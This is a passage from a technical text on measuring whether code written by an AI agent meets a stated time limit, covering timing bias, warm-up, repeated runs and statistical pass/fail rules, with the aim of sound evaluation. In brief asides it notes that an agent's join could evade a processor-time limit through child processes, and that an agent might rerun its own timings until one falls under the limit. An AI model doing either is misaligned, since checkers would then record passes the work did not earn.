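Parts of the set-up unrelated to the program can bias timing measurements. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (2009), Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues timed a small C loop while changing only the total size of the environment variables, the text settings that Unix systems pass to every process. The loop never used these variables, but its running time frequently changed by about 33%, and once by almost 300%.

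The system loads these settings into memory ahead of the call stack, which holds a function's local variables. A longer setting therefore shifts the stack and may put the variables in positions that the processor handles less efficiently. Each point in the experiment was the mean of five runs. More runs would not have helped, because the stack would have been in the same position each time.

Mytkowicz and colleagues found a similar effect in larger programs when they changed the link order, the order in which a build tool joins compiled files into one program. They built perlbench, a benchmark based on the Perl interpreter, with 33 link orders and measured its speed at the compiler's O3 optimisation level relative to the lower level O2. The ratio ranged from 0.92, a slowdown, to 1.10, a speed-up. For five of the 12 benchmarks, whether O3 seemed to help or hurt depended on the link order.

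These were extreme cases. On the same processor, the gap between the highest and lowest speed-up was typically only 0.02, although it was 0.08 on an older one. A 2% effect doesn't matter for a join that takes 300 ms under a 500 ms limit, but it can determine whether one that takes 495 ms passes. The processors are long out of date, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The mechanism remains relevant because current processors still depend on caches and on the alignment of code and data.

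In an experiment on stated limits, such a bias could differ between prompt versions. Suppose the test software puts the prompt version's name in an environment variable, such as "none" for one group and "limit-1000ms" for another. The groups then run with environments of different sizes, and a difference in their timings may have nothing to do with the agent's code. The same could happen if the name appears in a directory path that the system passes to the program.

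The simplest control is to give every program an identical environment, with neutral names of equal length. This makes comparisons fairer, but the shared layout may still happen to slow some programs down. Mytkowicz and colleagues therefore recommend setup randomisation, which means repeating the measurement in many different setups and summarising the results statistically. For the join, this could mean adding an unused environment variable of random length before starting each new process.

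*Stabilizer*, a compiler and runtime system from 2013, repeatedly moves a program's functions, stack frames and other data in memory while it runs. With this randomisation, the difference between the O2 and O3 optimisation levels across a standard benchmark suite was indistinguishable from noise. Many Linux systems randomise the position of the stack by default. Mytkowicz and colleagues switched this off to make their runs repeatable, but it should stay on when checking a limit, and the program should be run in several processes because each new process gets a new layout.

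### Sharing a processor

Running several of the 200 programs at once would save time, but it can distort the timings. *Reliable benchmarking* (Beyer, Löwe and Wendler, 2017) measured this effect using CPAchecker, a tool that analyses programs for errors, and reported the total processor time it needed for 2,414 C programs. The machine had two processors with eight physical cores each, and each physical core appeared to the operating system as two virtual cores.

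With two runs executing at a time, the total processor time was 16 hours when each run had its own physical core. The total rose to 25 hours, an increase of 53%, when both runs used the two virtual cores of one physical core. At that rate, a join that takes 350 ms with its own physical core would take about 535 ms on a shared one and fail a 500 ms limit.

Separate physical cores reduce the problem but don't remove it, because they share a cache and the connection to main memory. With eight runs on the eight cores of one processor, the total time was 22% higher than with one run at a time. The increase was 39% with Turbo Boost on, which raises the clock frequency when few cores are busy. A single busy core could run at 3.4 GHz, but eight could only run at 3.0 GHz. Heat can lower the frequency further during long sessions.

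How much a program slows down when others run alongside it depends on the program. Mareš ran one, two or four contest programs at a time on a four-core machine. Running four at a time raised the average running time by almost 20% for a task that used a lot of memory, but much less for one whose data mostly fitted in the cache. An experimenter therefore can't correct for parallel running by subtracting a constant. If tight limits lead the agent to write joins that use more memory, those joins will slow down more when other programs are running, and the measured response to the limits will be too small.

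It is safest to run one program at a time at a fixed clock frequency. Fixing the frequency usually means disabling the boost, which lengthens running times. Running one program at a time, Beyer and colleagues needed 13 hours in total with the boost and 16 without. The prompt should say whether the boost is on, because a join that takes 450 ms with the boost could exceed a 500 ms limit without it.

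Pinning, or restricting a process to chosen cores, is more disputed. Beyer and colleagues recommend it for parallel runs because the scheduler may otherwise move processes between cores. Mareš concluded that pinning made timings more variable for ordinary contest tasks. But in the detailed results for single runs, the pinned programs also had real-time priority, which increased variation even without pinning, so the experiment doesn't show that pinning alone makes timings more variable. Linux scheduling has also changed since the experiment in 2011. When two programs ran in parallel on a machine with two processors, pinning each program to one processor and its nearby memory made the timings steadier.

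A pinned program still shares its core with anything else the system schedules there, so the checker also has to keep other work off that core. Beyer and colleagues warn that Linux numbers cores differently on different machines, and two consecutive numbers may belong to the same physical core. Their open-source tool, BenchExec, reads the core layout from the system and assigns cores accordingly. It also isolates each run's files so that a program can't read a cache file left by an earlier run and appear faster than it is.

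The test software can distort the timings if it exchanges data with the program while the clock is running. In one of Mareš's tasks, the program had to answer about 100,000 queries from a separate judge process. Switching between the two processes made programs much slower than when they read the same queries from a file, and some slowed down far more than others. A checker should therefore load the tables into memory before starting the clock, as the full statement of the join's limit requires.

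### The order of the runs

Even a carefully prepared machine can change speed during a session. Suppose it slows down steadily by 4% while the checker measures the 200 joins, starting with the 50 from the version without a time limit and ending with the 50 from the 250 ms version. The measured times will be too long by an average of 0.5% in the first group and 3.5% in the last. If every join truly takes 490 ms, the last group will look about 15 ms slower than the first. This drift would hide a real improvement of 15 ms under the tightest limit.

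The checker should interleave the groups by taking one program from each of the four prompt versions, running these in random order, and continuing with the next four. The machine then slows by only 0.08% within each block of four, and no version always runs last. If each program needs ten runs, the checker should spread them over ten passes through the whole set instead of running them back to back. A short disturbance will then affect one run of many programs instead of all ten runs of one program, and taking each program's median can limit its effect.

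*The Right Call for Software Benchmarking* recommends designs of this kind, in simple random order or in blocks. It argues that uncontrolled machine states make an individual program's speed intractable to estimate, but that differences between programs can be estimated consistently. Those differences are enough to find the fastest of several programs, but not to check an absolute limit such as 500 ms.

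Including a reference program in every block helps bridge this gap. If the reference has a true value of 480 ms under the agreed conditions but measures 504 ms today, the machine is running 5% slow, and the checker can divide the other readings by 1.05. This correction is accurate only to the extent that the other programs slow down by the same factor as the reference. Parallel jobs, as in Mareš's contest tasks, break that assumption, and so can a different processor.

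### An audit on four processor models

In their audit of speed-up benchmarks, Chen and colleagues show how much the choice of processor can matter. They used four types of Google Cloud machine, two with Intel processors (offered since 2019 and 2024) and two with AMD processors (offered since 2021 and 2025). They replayed each of the 740 expert solutions, or reference patches, three times on each type, for a total of 12 replays per solution.

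Almost all the patches ran on every machine, but six tasks failed to produce a usable result in at least one replay. Most of these failures came from missing files or similar faults. One happened because the code used a processor instruction that some of the machines did not support.

To count as valid, a task had to satisfy its benchmark's own rule in all 12 replays:

| Benchmark | Rule for a valid task | Tasks valid in every replay |
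|---|---|---|
| GSO | Speed-up of at least 1.2 on each selected test (1.1 for some tasks) | 39 of 102 |
| SWE-Perf | Statistically supported gain of more than 5% | 11 of 140 |
| SWE-fficiency | Mean gain larger than twice the standard deviation of the patched code's timings | 411 of 498 |

Passing all 12 replays is a demanding test. A task with a 95% chance of passing each replay would pass all 12 only 54% of the time if the replays were independent. The low counts show that the verdict can change from one replay to the next. They don't mean that most GSO patches are useless, since most of them beat the original code every time.

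SWE-Perf did poorly because its effects were tiny, not because its measurements were noisier. The typical standard deviation across replays was about 43 times the median change in runtime, which was 0.03%. For GSO and SWE-fficiency, the median patch cut runtime by more than half, and the standard deviation was only 0.07 and 0.04 times the change, respectively. In 101 of the 138 SWE-Perf tasks with usable results, the median change was within five percentage points of zero.

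The comparison is slightly unfair to SWE-Perf because its score takes statistical significance into account, while the other two use plain ratios of running times. The raw gains in SWE-Perf may therefore be somewhat larger than 0.03%. Still, Chen and colleagues' explanation is plausible, since SWE-Perf times existing unit tests, while the other two use workloads meant to stress performance.

SWE-Perf reports a typical standard deviation of 1.41%. With that much variation, a join 5% below its limit has a margin of about 3.5 standard deviations, while one 0.03% below has almost none. Buying a quieter machine would make it only slightly easier to tell whether the second join meets its limit. The 1.41% combines differences between rounds on one machine with differences between machines, so it contains both noise and bias.

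### Elapsed time, processor time and instruction counts

The checker also has to decide which measurements to take. It can record elapsed time and processor time, and most modern processors can count the instructions a program executes.

| Measure | What it includes | What it misses | Limits it can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Computing, waiting and interruptions | How many cores worked at once | Elapsed time and latency |
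| Processor time | Computing on all cores, including stalls while data arrives from memory | Waiting for disks, networks or timers | Processor time |
| Instruction count | Instructions executed on all cores | Waiting and the cost of cache misses | Limits defined in instructions |

Beyer and colleagues advise against measuring elapsed time with the ordinary system clock, which can jump when the computer corrects its time. Operating systems also offer a steady clock that only moves forward.

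Processor time can still be noisy, even though it leaves out periods when another program has the core. A program that waits for a shared cache or memory connection still occupies its core, so the system counts the wait as processor time. The increases of 53%, 22% and 39% in those experiments were all in processor time.

Measured processor time can also be far too low. Many Linux tools add the time of a child process, a process started by the program, only after the child has ended and the parent has collected its result. In a 2013 competition for program verifiers, one entry ran several analyses in child processes, and its measured processor time was much too low. The organisers discovered this by chance and had to repeat the runs. An agent's join could likewise escape a limit on processor time, even by accident, by handing the work to child processes. BenchExec avoids this by having the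 operating system measure the whole group of processes together.

The checker cannot use processor time to decide whether a join meets a limit on elapsed time, but it can use it to help explain a slow run. If a single-threaded join takes 600 ms of elapsed time and 490 ms of processor time, it spent 110 ms waiting or interrupted. Since the tables are already in memory, an interruption is the likely cause. If both figures are 600 ms, the checker should look for a lower processor clock speed, other work competing for the same hardware, or a slow program.

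Instruction counts are far steadier than either clock. For *COFFE*, a benchmark for the efficiency of model-written code, Peng, Wan and colleagues (2025) ran each reference solution 12 times and dropped the highest and lowest readings. The remaining execution times had a standard deviation of 2.37% to 5.65% of the mean, depending on the source of the tasks, compared with 0.003% to 0.005% for instruction counts. The correlation between counts and times was 0.96 to 1.00, where 1 means that they rise together in a straight line.

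The argument for replacing time with counts rests on a standard equation:

processor time = instructions × cycles per instruction × time per cycle.

Cycles per instruction depend on the program as well as the machine. An instruction can take hundreds of cycles if it needs data from main memory, compared with only a few if the data is in the nearest cache. Peng and colleagues nevertheless treat the last two factors as properties of the machine, and only the instruction count as dependent on the program.

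Suppose one join executes 1.5 billion instructions at 0.8 cycles each on a 3 GHz processor, and another executes 1.2 billion at 1.5 cycles each. The first takes 1.2 billion cycles, or 400 ms, and the second takes 1.8 billion, or 600 ms. The second join executes fewer instructions but exceeds the 500 ms limit, which the first one meets.

The high correlations don't rule out such cases. If running times range from a few milliseconds to several seconds, a 20% discrepancy near 500 ms barely lowers the correlation. Peng and colleagues also compared the two measures on the original correctness tests, which usually have small inputs. Cache misses probably had little effect on those tests, but they would matter more in a join of a million rows.

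Polish programming contests have used instruction counts as their official time for more than a decade. Dietrich and Kostka (2025), in *Virtual Time Measurement in Programming Contests*, describe how the Polish Olympiad in Informatics introduced them. In 2008 the organisers re-evaluated all first-round submissions using instruction counts and found correlations above 0.998 with ordinary timings. In the 2011 final they judged every submission both ways and gave contestants the better score. From the next school year, they based scores only on instruction counts.

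To turn instruction counts into seconds, the organisers use a test program that took exactly one second on a reference machine. If that program executes 2 billion instructions, a submission that executes 1 billion has a virtual time of 0.5 seconds. Other programs on the machine don't add to the count, so the organisers can judge many submissions in parallel on different kinds of hardware. A submission just below the limit also gets the same verdict if they judge it again.

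Dietrich and Kostka acknowledge that the instruction count treats all memory accesses as equally slow, and that the contest still needs a separate limit on real time because a sleeping program executes no instructions. The counter also ignores work that the operating system does for the program. Two other major Polish contests kept ordinary timing because their more experienced participants were used to it.

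Dietrich and Kostka report highly consistent instruction counts across machines, while Peng and colleagues write that the same solution has different counts on different machines. Both may be right, because a contest judge can run the same compiled file everywhere, but a Python program also executes the instructions of its interpreter and libraries, which may differ between installations. Counts for the join are therefore comparable only if every machine has exactly the same software, and even then a library may run different instructions on different processors.

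Instruction counts are still unsuitable for judging "under 500 ms" unless the prompt defines the limit in virtual time, but they are very useful for detecting whether the agent writes different programs under different limits. Suppose a join written under the tight limit does 3% less work than one written under the loose limit. With 5% timing noise, the checker would need about 22 runs of each join before a 3% difference reached two standard errors, whereas one instruction count of each would be enough to detect it. The checker should still measure time, because an agent that rearranges data to avoid cache misses may make its join much faster without lowering the count.

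### Moving a limit to another machine

Sometimes the agreed machine is unavailable or too slow for the number of runs needed. Testers then usually time a reference program on both machines and scale the limit by the ratio of the two times. If the reference program takes 400 ms on the agreed machine and 500 ms on the new one, the ratio is 1.25, so a limit of 500 ms becomes 625 ms.

This works if the new machine slows all programs by the same factor, but memory-bound programs, which spend much of their time waiting for data, often slow by a different factor. In Beyer and colleagues' experiment, the boost raised the frequency of a single busy core by 31%, from 2.6 to 3.4 GHz, but total processor time fell from 16 hours to 13, a speedup of only about 23%. A likely reason is that main memory did not speed up with the core.

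Suppose the new machine computes 1.5 times as fast as the agreed one but has equally slow memory:

| Program | Computing on the agreed machine | Waiting for memory there | Total there | Total on the new machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference program | 450 ms | 0 ms | 450 ms | 300 ms |
| Join A | 150 ms | 300 ms | 450 ms | 400 ms |
| Join B | 600 ms | 0 ms | 600 ms | 400 ms |

Joins A and B both take 400 ms on the new machine, but only join A meets the 500 ms limit on the original machine. The reference program gives a ratio of two thirds, which lowers the limit to 333 ms, so join A wrongly fails. A memory-bound reference that behaved like join A would give a limit of 444 ms, and join B would wrongly pass. No single limit on the new machine can pass join A and fail join B, because they take the same time there.

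The checker should therefore time several reference programs that resemble what the agent writes, including at least one that mostly computes and one that mostly waits for memory. These have to run on the full-size tables, since smaller tables might fit in the cache and hide the difference. If all the ratios are close together, one scaled limit is enough. If they range from 0.67 to 0.89, as here, the checker can pass programs that take less than 333 ms on the new machine and fail those that take more than 444 ms, provided the references cover the range of the agent's programs. It has to time the programs in between on the agreed machine.

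Cycles per instruction can narrow this range. If a join and one of the references need about the same number of cycles per instruction on the new machine, that reference's ratio is probably the best one to use. This is only a rough guide, because a high figure can also come from slow arithmetic or mispredicted branches.

If the reference's average time is uncertain by 1% on each machine, the ratio is uncertain by about 1.4%, which shifts a 500 ms limit by 7 ms. Running the reference more often reduces this error, but running the tested programs more often doesn't, because they all share the same ratio. The checker should repeat the reference timings after any change to the software or the machine's settings, because the old ratio may no longer hold.

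## Warm-up and the levels at which to repeat

Even on a well-prepared machine, a join may take 900 ms on its first call and 450 ms on its tenth, so whether it meets a 500 ms limit depends on which calls the limit applies to.

### What slows the first calls

Part of the delay comes from loading modules and filling caches. The effect is larger in Java, JavaScript and several other languages because their programs run on a virtual machine, software that at first interprets the code slowly, step by step. It tracks which loops and functions run often and translates those into fast machine code while the program continues. This just-in-time compilation takes processor time, and the program's speed changes when it switches to the new machine code. The standard Python interpreter has only an experimental just-in-time compiler, which is off by default in version 3.14, so the join's warm-up should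 be short.

Garbage collection, which frees memory that the program no longer needs, can slow any call. It starts when enough new objects have accumulated, so it may interrupt one call and not the next. Users wait for it as they do for any other work, so the measured time should include it unless the limit excludes it.

The language's own software has to start before a program can run. Barrett, Bolz-Tereick and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Machine Warmup Blows Hot and Cold*, measured this delay on a Linux computer that they rebooted before every start. A C program reached its first line in less than 1 ms. The most widely used Java virtual machine took 147 ms, PyPy (a version of Python with just-in-time compilation) took 440 ms, and a Ruby implementation called JRuby+Truffle took 2.66 seconds. The versions are about ten years old, but delays this long can determine whether a program meets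 its limit. If a 500 ms limit included start-up, the PyPy program would have 60 ms left for its work, and the Ruby program would exceed the limit before running its first line.

All these delays count for a command-line tool but hardly matter for a long-running server, so an average of start-up and steady timings would describe neither use. Georges, Buytaert and Eeckhout (2007), in *Statistically Rigorous Java Performance Evaluation*, recommend a separate design for each case. To measure start-up performance, the checker runs the program once in a new process for each timing. To measure steady performance, it starts several processes and takes several timings in each after the program has settled.

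A run in a new process may not be fully cold, because the tool's files may still be in memory from an earlier run. The limit should therefore specify whether it covers the first run after a reboot or any run in a new process.

### Programs that settle late or never

For a warm limit, the usual method is to discard the first few calls and treat the rest as a steady state, in which timings vary around a fixed level. Barrett and colleagues tested whether programs reach a steady state. They ran six small benchmark programs, each written in seven languages, in 30 new processes with 2,000 executions per process. Before each process, they rebooted the computer and waited for it to return to its starting temperature. They also kept the network off.

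A changepoint algorithm then identified where the level or spread of the timings shifted. The researchers called a process steady if its last 500 executions showed no meaningful shift. Across the three machines they used, only 30.0% to 43.5% of the combinations of language implementation and benchmark behaved well in all 30 processes, meaning that they either got faster and stayed fast or kept the same speed throughout.

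On one Linux machine, 17.9% of the processes settled at a slower speed than they had reached earlier, and 9.6% never settled. Many programs also behaved differently from one process to the next, even with the same code, input and machine. Compilation and garbage collection explained some of the shifts in speed. One program on PyPy gradually slowed as garbage collection took longer, apparently because of a memory leak. Other shifts had no visible cause. Programs that settled tended to do so either within about ten executions or only after hundreds.

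Virtual machine developers have tuned their software on small programs like these for years, so ordinary code might behave differently. *Towards effective assessment of steady state performance in Java software* (Traini, Cortellessa and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested 586 benchmarks from 30 open-source Java projects. Each benchmark ran in ten processes, with at least five minutes and 3,000 measurements per process. Overall, 10.9% of processes never reached a steady state. Every benchmark settled in at least one process, but 43.5% failed to settle in at least one other.

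For a limit check, the size of the error matters more than the number of unsettled processes. In processes that did settle, measurements from before that point typically differed from later ones by about 42%. With the same early period removed from both, processes that never settled typically differed from steady processes of the same benchmark by only 2%, and by about 5% on average. Measuring too early therefore usually causes a much larger error than measuring a program that never settles. In the unsettled processes, the first 5 seconds of running removed most of the error, and running for more than 30 seconds helped little more.

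### How many calls to discard

A fixed number of discarded warm-up calls will be too small for some programs and larger than necessary for others. Traini and colleagues compared the warm-up times that developers had chosen for their projects with when each process settled. The developers' setting was at least 5 seconds too long in 48% of processes and at least 5 seconds too short in 32%. When it was too short, the result was off by 5% or more in over half of cases.

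Rules that use the timings to decide when warm-up ends also make mistakes. A common rule, from Georges and colleagues, ends the warm-up when the standard deviation of recent timings falls below a small percentage of their mean. With a threshold of 1%, it detected a steady state in 78.1% of the processes that Barrett and colleagues had classified as having none. Traini and colleagues tried three newer rules. The most cautious brought 91% of benchmarks within 5% of their steady value, but took an average of 283 seconds per benchmark. The fastest took 93 seconds, but ended the warm-up too early in 39% of processes.

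Kalibera and Jones (2013), in *Rigorous Benchmarking in Reasonable Time*, distinguish two goals of a warm-up, initialisation and independence. A program is initialised once its obvious start-up work is over. Its timings are independent once earlier ones no longer help to predict later ones, which the usual formulas for averages require. On one machine, the Java benchmark avrora needed 128 executions to reach independence, but the rule from Georges and colleagues ended the warm-up after one. Another benchmark, lusearch, needed only five, but the rule ended its warm-up after 247.

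Kalibera and Jones recommend checking for warm-up by looking at plots of about 300 executions from each of three processes. Inspecting the plots takes about a minute per program, but running each of 200 joins 900 times at 450 ms per call would take more than 22 hours. Plotting a few joins from each prompt version is more realistic.

If a program's successive timings never become independent, Kalibera and Jones advise taking the same execution from every process, for example always the tenth, because trends tend to repeat from one process to the next. Barrett and colleagues object that this choice can bias the result when timings follow a cycle. Suppose garbage collection slows every third execution of a join to 560 ms, while the others take 440 ms. A check that always takes the tenth execution would find that the join meets a 500 ms limit, even though the ninth exceeds it.

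A limit check can avoid this problem by defining which calls count. The full statement of the join's limit excludes the first three calls in each process but doesn't specify how many later calls to include. If a join takes 560 ms for its first 50 calls and 440 ms after that, the median of calls 4 to 33 is 560 ms, but the median of calls 4 to 203 is 440 ms. The prompt should give a range based on how long a process normally runs, such as "calls 4 to 33". Then even a program that never settles has a definite true value. In the garbage collection example, the median over that range is 440 ms, and the join passes.

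A fixed range also makes comparisons between prompt versions fairer. An automatic rule may discard five calls of one join and twelve of another, so part of the measured difference between them could come from the rule. According to Kalibera and Jones, the choice of executions can change a result by tens of percent.

### SWE-Opt's procedure

Sarıkayak and colleagues use an automatic procedure in SWE-Opt, a recent benchmark for model-written code. They run each workload in several fresh containers, which are isolated environments started from the same stored image. The table applies their settings to a join that takes 450 ms.

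| Step | Settings | For the join |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration, once per workload on the original code | 3 untimed calls, then 3 to 10 timed ones, stopping after 1 second if there are at least 3; the median time sets the number of calls per measurement window, between 5 and 1,000 | 3 timed calls, 5 calls per window |
| Warm-up | 5 to 12 calls, ending once the last four have a standard deviation below 8% of their mean | 5 calls if the timings are stable |
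| Measurement | 5 to 12 windows, each reduced to the median of its calls | At least 25 calls, or about 11 seconds of running time |
| Stopping | Relative interval width of at most 0.1, or 12 windows, or 30 seconds with at least 5 windows | 5 windows if the timings are stable |

The number of calls per window is 0.36 seconds divided by the median time, rounded up and kept between the two bounds. For the join this gives 1, so the minimum of 5 applies. A function that takes 2 ms would get 180 calls per window. The software restores the input data before each call and doesn't count the time this takes.

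A program that is still getting faster can pass the warm-up test. Four timings of 530, 500, 470 and 440 ms have a mean of 485 ms and a standard deviation of 38.7 ms, just under 8% of the mean. They pass even though each call is 30 ms faster than the one before. A limit check would need a stricter threshold or a longer warm-up. The weakness matters less for SWE-Opt, because it compares two versions of the same library code and many of its expert solutions bring large gains.

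The stopping rule uses a confidence interval for the mean, which is a range calculated so that it would contain the true mean in a given share of repeated experiments, here 90%. With n windows, the relative width is

2 × 1.645 × standard deviation / (√n × mean).

A width of 0.1 means an uncertainty of 5% on each side, or 25 ms near a 500 ms limit. This is precise enough for Sarıkayak and colleagues, who only accept a speed-up if it is at least twice the widest relevant interval, but it is too coarse to show whether a join that takes 490 ms meets the limit.

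The factor 1.645 comes from the normal distribution and is too small for five windows, because a standard deviation calculated from five values is very uncertain. Student's t distribution, which allows for this uncertainty, gives 2.13. SWE-Opt's interval is therefore 23% too narrow at five windows and would contain the true mean about 82% of the time instead of 90%. Stopping as soon as the interval looks narrow lowers that percentage further, because it selects sets of timings that happen to agree. Stopping rules that also depend on the limit need a separate correction. With twelve windows, the correct factor is 1.80 and the interval is only 8% too narrow.

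SWE-Opt also turns garbage collection off during timing. This makes comparisons steadier, but a limit check should leave it on. If a join spends 60 of its 530 ms on garbage collection, the check would measure 470 ms with collection off and wrongly pass the join.

### Timings, restarts and machines

Measuring more windows in one process cannot average out effects specific to that process, such as its memory layout or which functions the virtual machine compiled. Restarting the program varies these effects, but averaging out differences between machines requires using more machines.

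One timing can therefore be written as

timing = true value + machine effect + restart effect + remaining noise.

Suppose the three effects are independent, average zero, and have variances (squared standard deviations) M, R and E. The checker uses m machines, starts the program r times on each, and takes k timings per process. The average of several independent values has the variance of one value divided by their number. There are m machine effects, m × r restart effects and m × r × k separate noise values, so

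variance of the mean = M/m + R/(m × r) + E/(m × r × k).

Extra timings within a process shrink only the last term. Extra restarts shrink the last two, and extra machines shrink all three.

If the limit names one particular machine, the first term disappears. Suppose the standard deviation is 4% between restarts and 2% between timings within a process, so that R is 16 and E is 4 in squared percentage points. The square root of the variance of the mean is the standard error, which describes how far the mean typically lies from the true value. Thirty timings can give very different standard errors:

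| Plan | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 process, 30 timings | √(16 + 4/30) | 4.0% |
| 3 restarts of 10 timings | √(16/3 + 4/30) | 2.3% |
| 10 restarts of 3 timings | √(16/10 + 4/30) | 1.3% |
| 30 restarts of 1 timing | √(16/30 + 4/30) | 0.8% |

A checker that runs only one process can't detect variation between processes. The 30 timings within that process vary by only 2%, which suggests a standard error of 2%/√30, or 0.4%. For a join with a true value of 490 ms, that is about 2 ms, but the real uncertainty is about 20 ms.

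Whether measurements vary more between processes or within them depends on the program. Kalibera and Jones ran Java benchmarks in 30 processes with 40 executions each. The lusearch benchmark varied by 30.3% between processes and 3.3% within them, while bloat varied by 3.7% between processes and 14.1% within them.

### Choosing the number of timings per restart

Thirty restarts are the most precise plan in the table, but they also take the longest, since each one repeats the start-up and the warm-up calls. Let a restart cost A seconds, including warm-up, and each timing B seconds. On one machine, r restarts of k timings take r × (A + k × B) seconds, and the variance of the mean is (R + E/k)/r. More restarts raise the time and lower the variance in the same proportion, so the best k is the one that minimises their product:

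(R + E/k) × (A + k × B).

When multiplied out, only two parts of this expression depend on k. One is k × R × B, which grows with k, and the other is E × A/k, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of timings per restart is

k = √((A/B) × (E/R)).

Kalibera and Jones give this rule for any number of levels and round the result up. Their longer report, *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals* (2020), contains the proofs.

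For the join, suppose a restart with its three uncounted calls takes 4 seconds, and each timing takes 1 second, including generating new tables. The best k is then √(4 × 4/16), or 1. In 70 seconds the checker could make 14 restarts of one timing, with a standard error of 1.2%, or 10 restarts of three, with a standard error of 1.3%. The second plan is nearly as precise and also lets the checker estimate how much timings vary within a process. Using it for 200 joins would take just under four hours.

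This plan assumes that the join is stable after its third call, so that calls 4 to 6 can represent calls 4 to 33. If plots show that the measurements drift or cycle, the checker has to run the whole range in each process and reduce the measurements to one figure.

Among the Java benchmarks, the best number of timings per process was 1 for lusearch and 10 for bloat. To get a 95% confidence interval extending 5% on each side of the mean, lusearch needed 139 processes and bloat needed 7. Using the same number of repeats for every program would therefore give uneven precision.

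To find R and E, Kalibera and Jones recommend a preliminary experiment with 20 to 30 repeats at each level, or about 10 at the lower levels if time is short. The variance within processes estimates E directly. The variance between the process averages is larger than R because each average still contains some of the noise within its process, so the checker subtracts E/k. In the example with three timings per process, the averages have an expected variance of about 17.3, and subtracting 4/3 gives R = 16.

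The checker should compute the confidence interval from one average per process, treating those averages as the only data. With 10 restarts and three timings per restart, the 95% interval is typically about 3.0% on each side of the mean. Treating the 30 timings as independent would shrink it to about 1.6%, because the formula would count each restart's effect three times. For a limit on the median call, the checker can use one median per process in the same way.

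Ten restarts are often a reasonable number. When Barrett and colleagues drew smaller samples from their 30 processes, ten gave results very similar to the full set, while two gave poor ones. According to Kalibera and Jones, the estimate of the variation itself becomes unreliable with fewer than five.

In compiled languages, the build can be another level at which to repeat, because each build may arrange the code differently. Kalibera and Jones repeated the link-order experiment of Mytkowicz and colleagues and confirmed that link order affects performance for small inputs. With full-size inputs and randomised code layouts, no benchmark varied by more than 1.7%. But two benchmarks ran consistently slower with random layouts, by 3.3% and 6.8%, so randomising the layout can change the average as well as the spread.

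Differences between machines matter if the limit covers every machine of a certain model. Suppose timings differ between such machines with a standard deviation of 3%. Ten restarts with three timings each on one machine then give a standard error of 3.3%, and more restarts on that machine could never bring it below 3%. Spreading the same ten restarts over five machines lowers the standard error to 1.9%. The programs that the agent writes for the same prompt also vary, and only more runs of the agent reduce the error from that variation.

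## Deciding pass or fail from repeated measurements

After the restarts, the checker has a handful of timings for each join, one per process, and has to turn them into a verdict. Suppose the timings are independent and follow a bell curve around the true value with standard deviation σ. If the checker averages n of them and declares a violation when the average is above the cut-off, then

chance of a declared violation = Φ(√n × (true value − cut-off) / σ).

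Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1.645) is 95%. For a compliant program, the chance of reporting a violation is the risk of a false violation. For a violating program, 100% minus that chance is the risk of a false pass. For each agent, f is the average risk of a false violation over its compliant programs, and g is the average risk of a false pass over its violating programs.

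### Six rules for the same timings

If a join's true time is 480 ms, the limit is 500 ms and the noise has a standard deviation of 25 ms, a single run goes over the limit 21% of the time. This happens when the noise adds more than 20 ms, or 0.8 standard deviations. The table compares six rules, all with the cut-off at the limit, for this join and for one with a true time of 520 ms.

| Rule | 480 ms join fails | 520 ms join passes |
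|---|---|---|
| One run | 21% | 21% |
| Fail if any of 5 runs is over the limit | 70% | 0.04% |
| Fail if any of 10 runs is over the limit | 91% | almost never |
| Median of 5 runs | 7% | 7% |
| Mean of 5 runs | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Fastest of 5 runs | 0.04% | 70% |

Under the two strict rules, the same code is more likely to fail the more times it is run. A join with a 79% chance of staying under the limit in one run has a 30% chance of doing so five times in a row and a 9% chance of doing so ten times. The fastest-of-5 rule has the opposite fault, because a join that is too slow still passes if one run happens to finish under the limit.

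Both kinds of rule in effect move the limit. With a 500 ms limit, a join whose true value is about 528 ms has an even chance of passing the fastest-of-5 rule, and one whose true value is about 472 ms has an even chance of getting all five runs under the limit. Two teams could therefore both report that they "ran it five times against 500 ms" even though their effective limits were 56 ms apart.

Judging by a single run favors neither passing nor failing, but it is unreliable. In one task from the Mercury benchmark, the supposedly faster solution only reorders some conditions. Le and colleagues ran it and the standard solution 30 times each, found no significant difference, and concluded that the reported gain was probably noise.

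### Rerunning only the failures

Test systems often rerun a failed test automatically and accept a pass on any attempt. With up to four reruns, this is equivalent to the fastest-of-5 rule, and the 520 ms join passes 70% of the time. Even one rerun raises its chance of passing from 21% to 38%. An agent that times its own code and stops at the first reading under 500 ms makes the same mistake.

Drug makers have also retested products until they passed, which the FDA, the US drug regulator, calls "testing into compliance" in its 2022 guidance. The FDA wants firms to set the maximum number of retests in advance and to count every result, including failures, unless they find an error in the original test. It also warns that averaging can hide failing results. If a drug must contain between 90% and 110% of the labelled dose, results of 89%, 90% and 91% average 90%, which would pass, and so do results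 of 80%, 85% and 105%. The first set tends to confirm the original failure, while the second suggests that the test is unreliable.

More careful reruns don't prevent false passes on the first run if only the failures are rerun. Suppose each join is run once, and any join that takes over 500 ms is run five more times and judged by the mean of those five runs. The 480 ms join now fails only 0.8% of the time, but the 520 ms join passes 24% of the time, mostly because it passes on the first run 21% of the time and isn't rerun.

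The checker should instead rerun close results on both sides of the limit. For example, it could pass joins whose first run takes under 460 ms, fail those whose first run takes over 540 ms, and decide the rest on the mean of five new runs. Both error rates are then 3.7%, the same as when every join is run five times, and a 400 ms join nearly always needs only one run.

### When every run must pass

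Some limits apply to every run. A program that steers a machine, for example, may have to answer before each control cycle ends. If one run takes longer than that under the agreed conditions, the program has broken the limit, even if its average time is within it.

Whether a slow run is a real violation depends on what caused it. If garbage collection makes the join exceed 500 ms in a fifth of its runs, users will experience the same delays, so these are real violations. If a backup job on the test machine causes the slow runs, they are measurement error, and the any-of-5 rule wrongly counts them as violations. The timings may look the same in both cases, so a rule about every run needs a test machine with much less interference than a rule about the typical run does.

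A rule that every run must pass also needs a fixed number of runs, because each extra run makes the test harder. If the 25 ms of noise comes from the machine, a join needs a true time of about 436 ms to have a 95% chance of passing all ten runs. Passing all ten is also weak evidence that a program always meets the limit, since a program that breaks it in 10% of runs will still pass all ten 35% of the time. A limit on a percentile is stricter than a limit on the typical run but looser than a limit on every run, and it needs its own calculation.

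### How many runs a verdict needs

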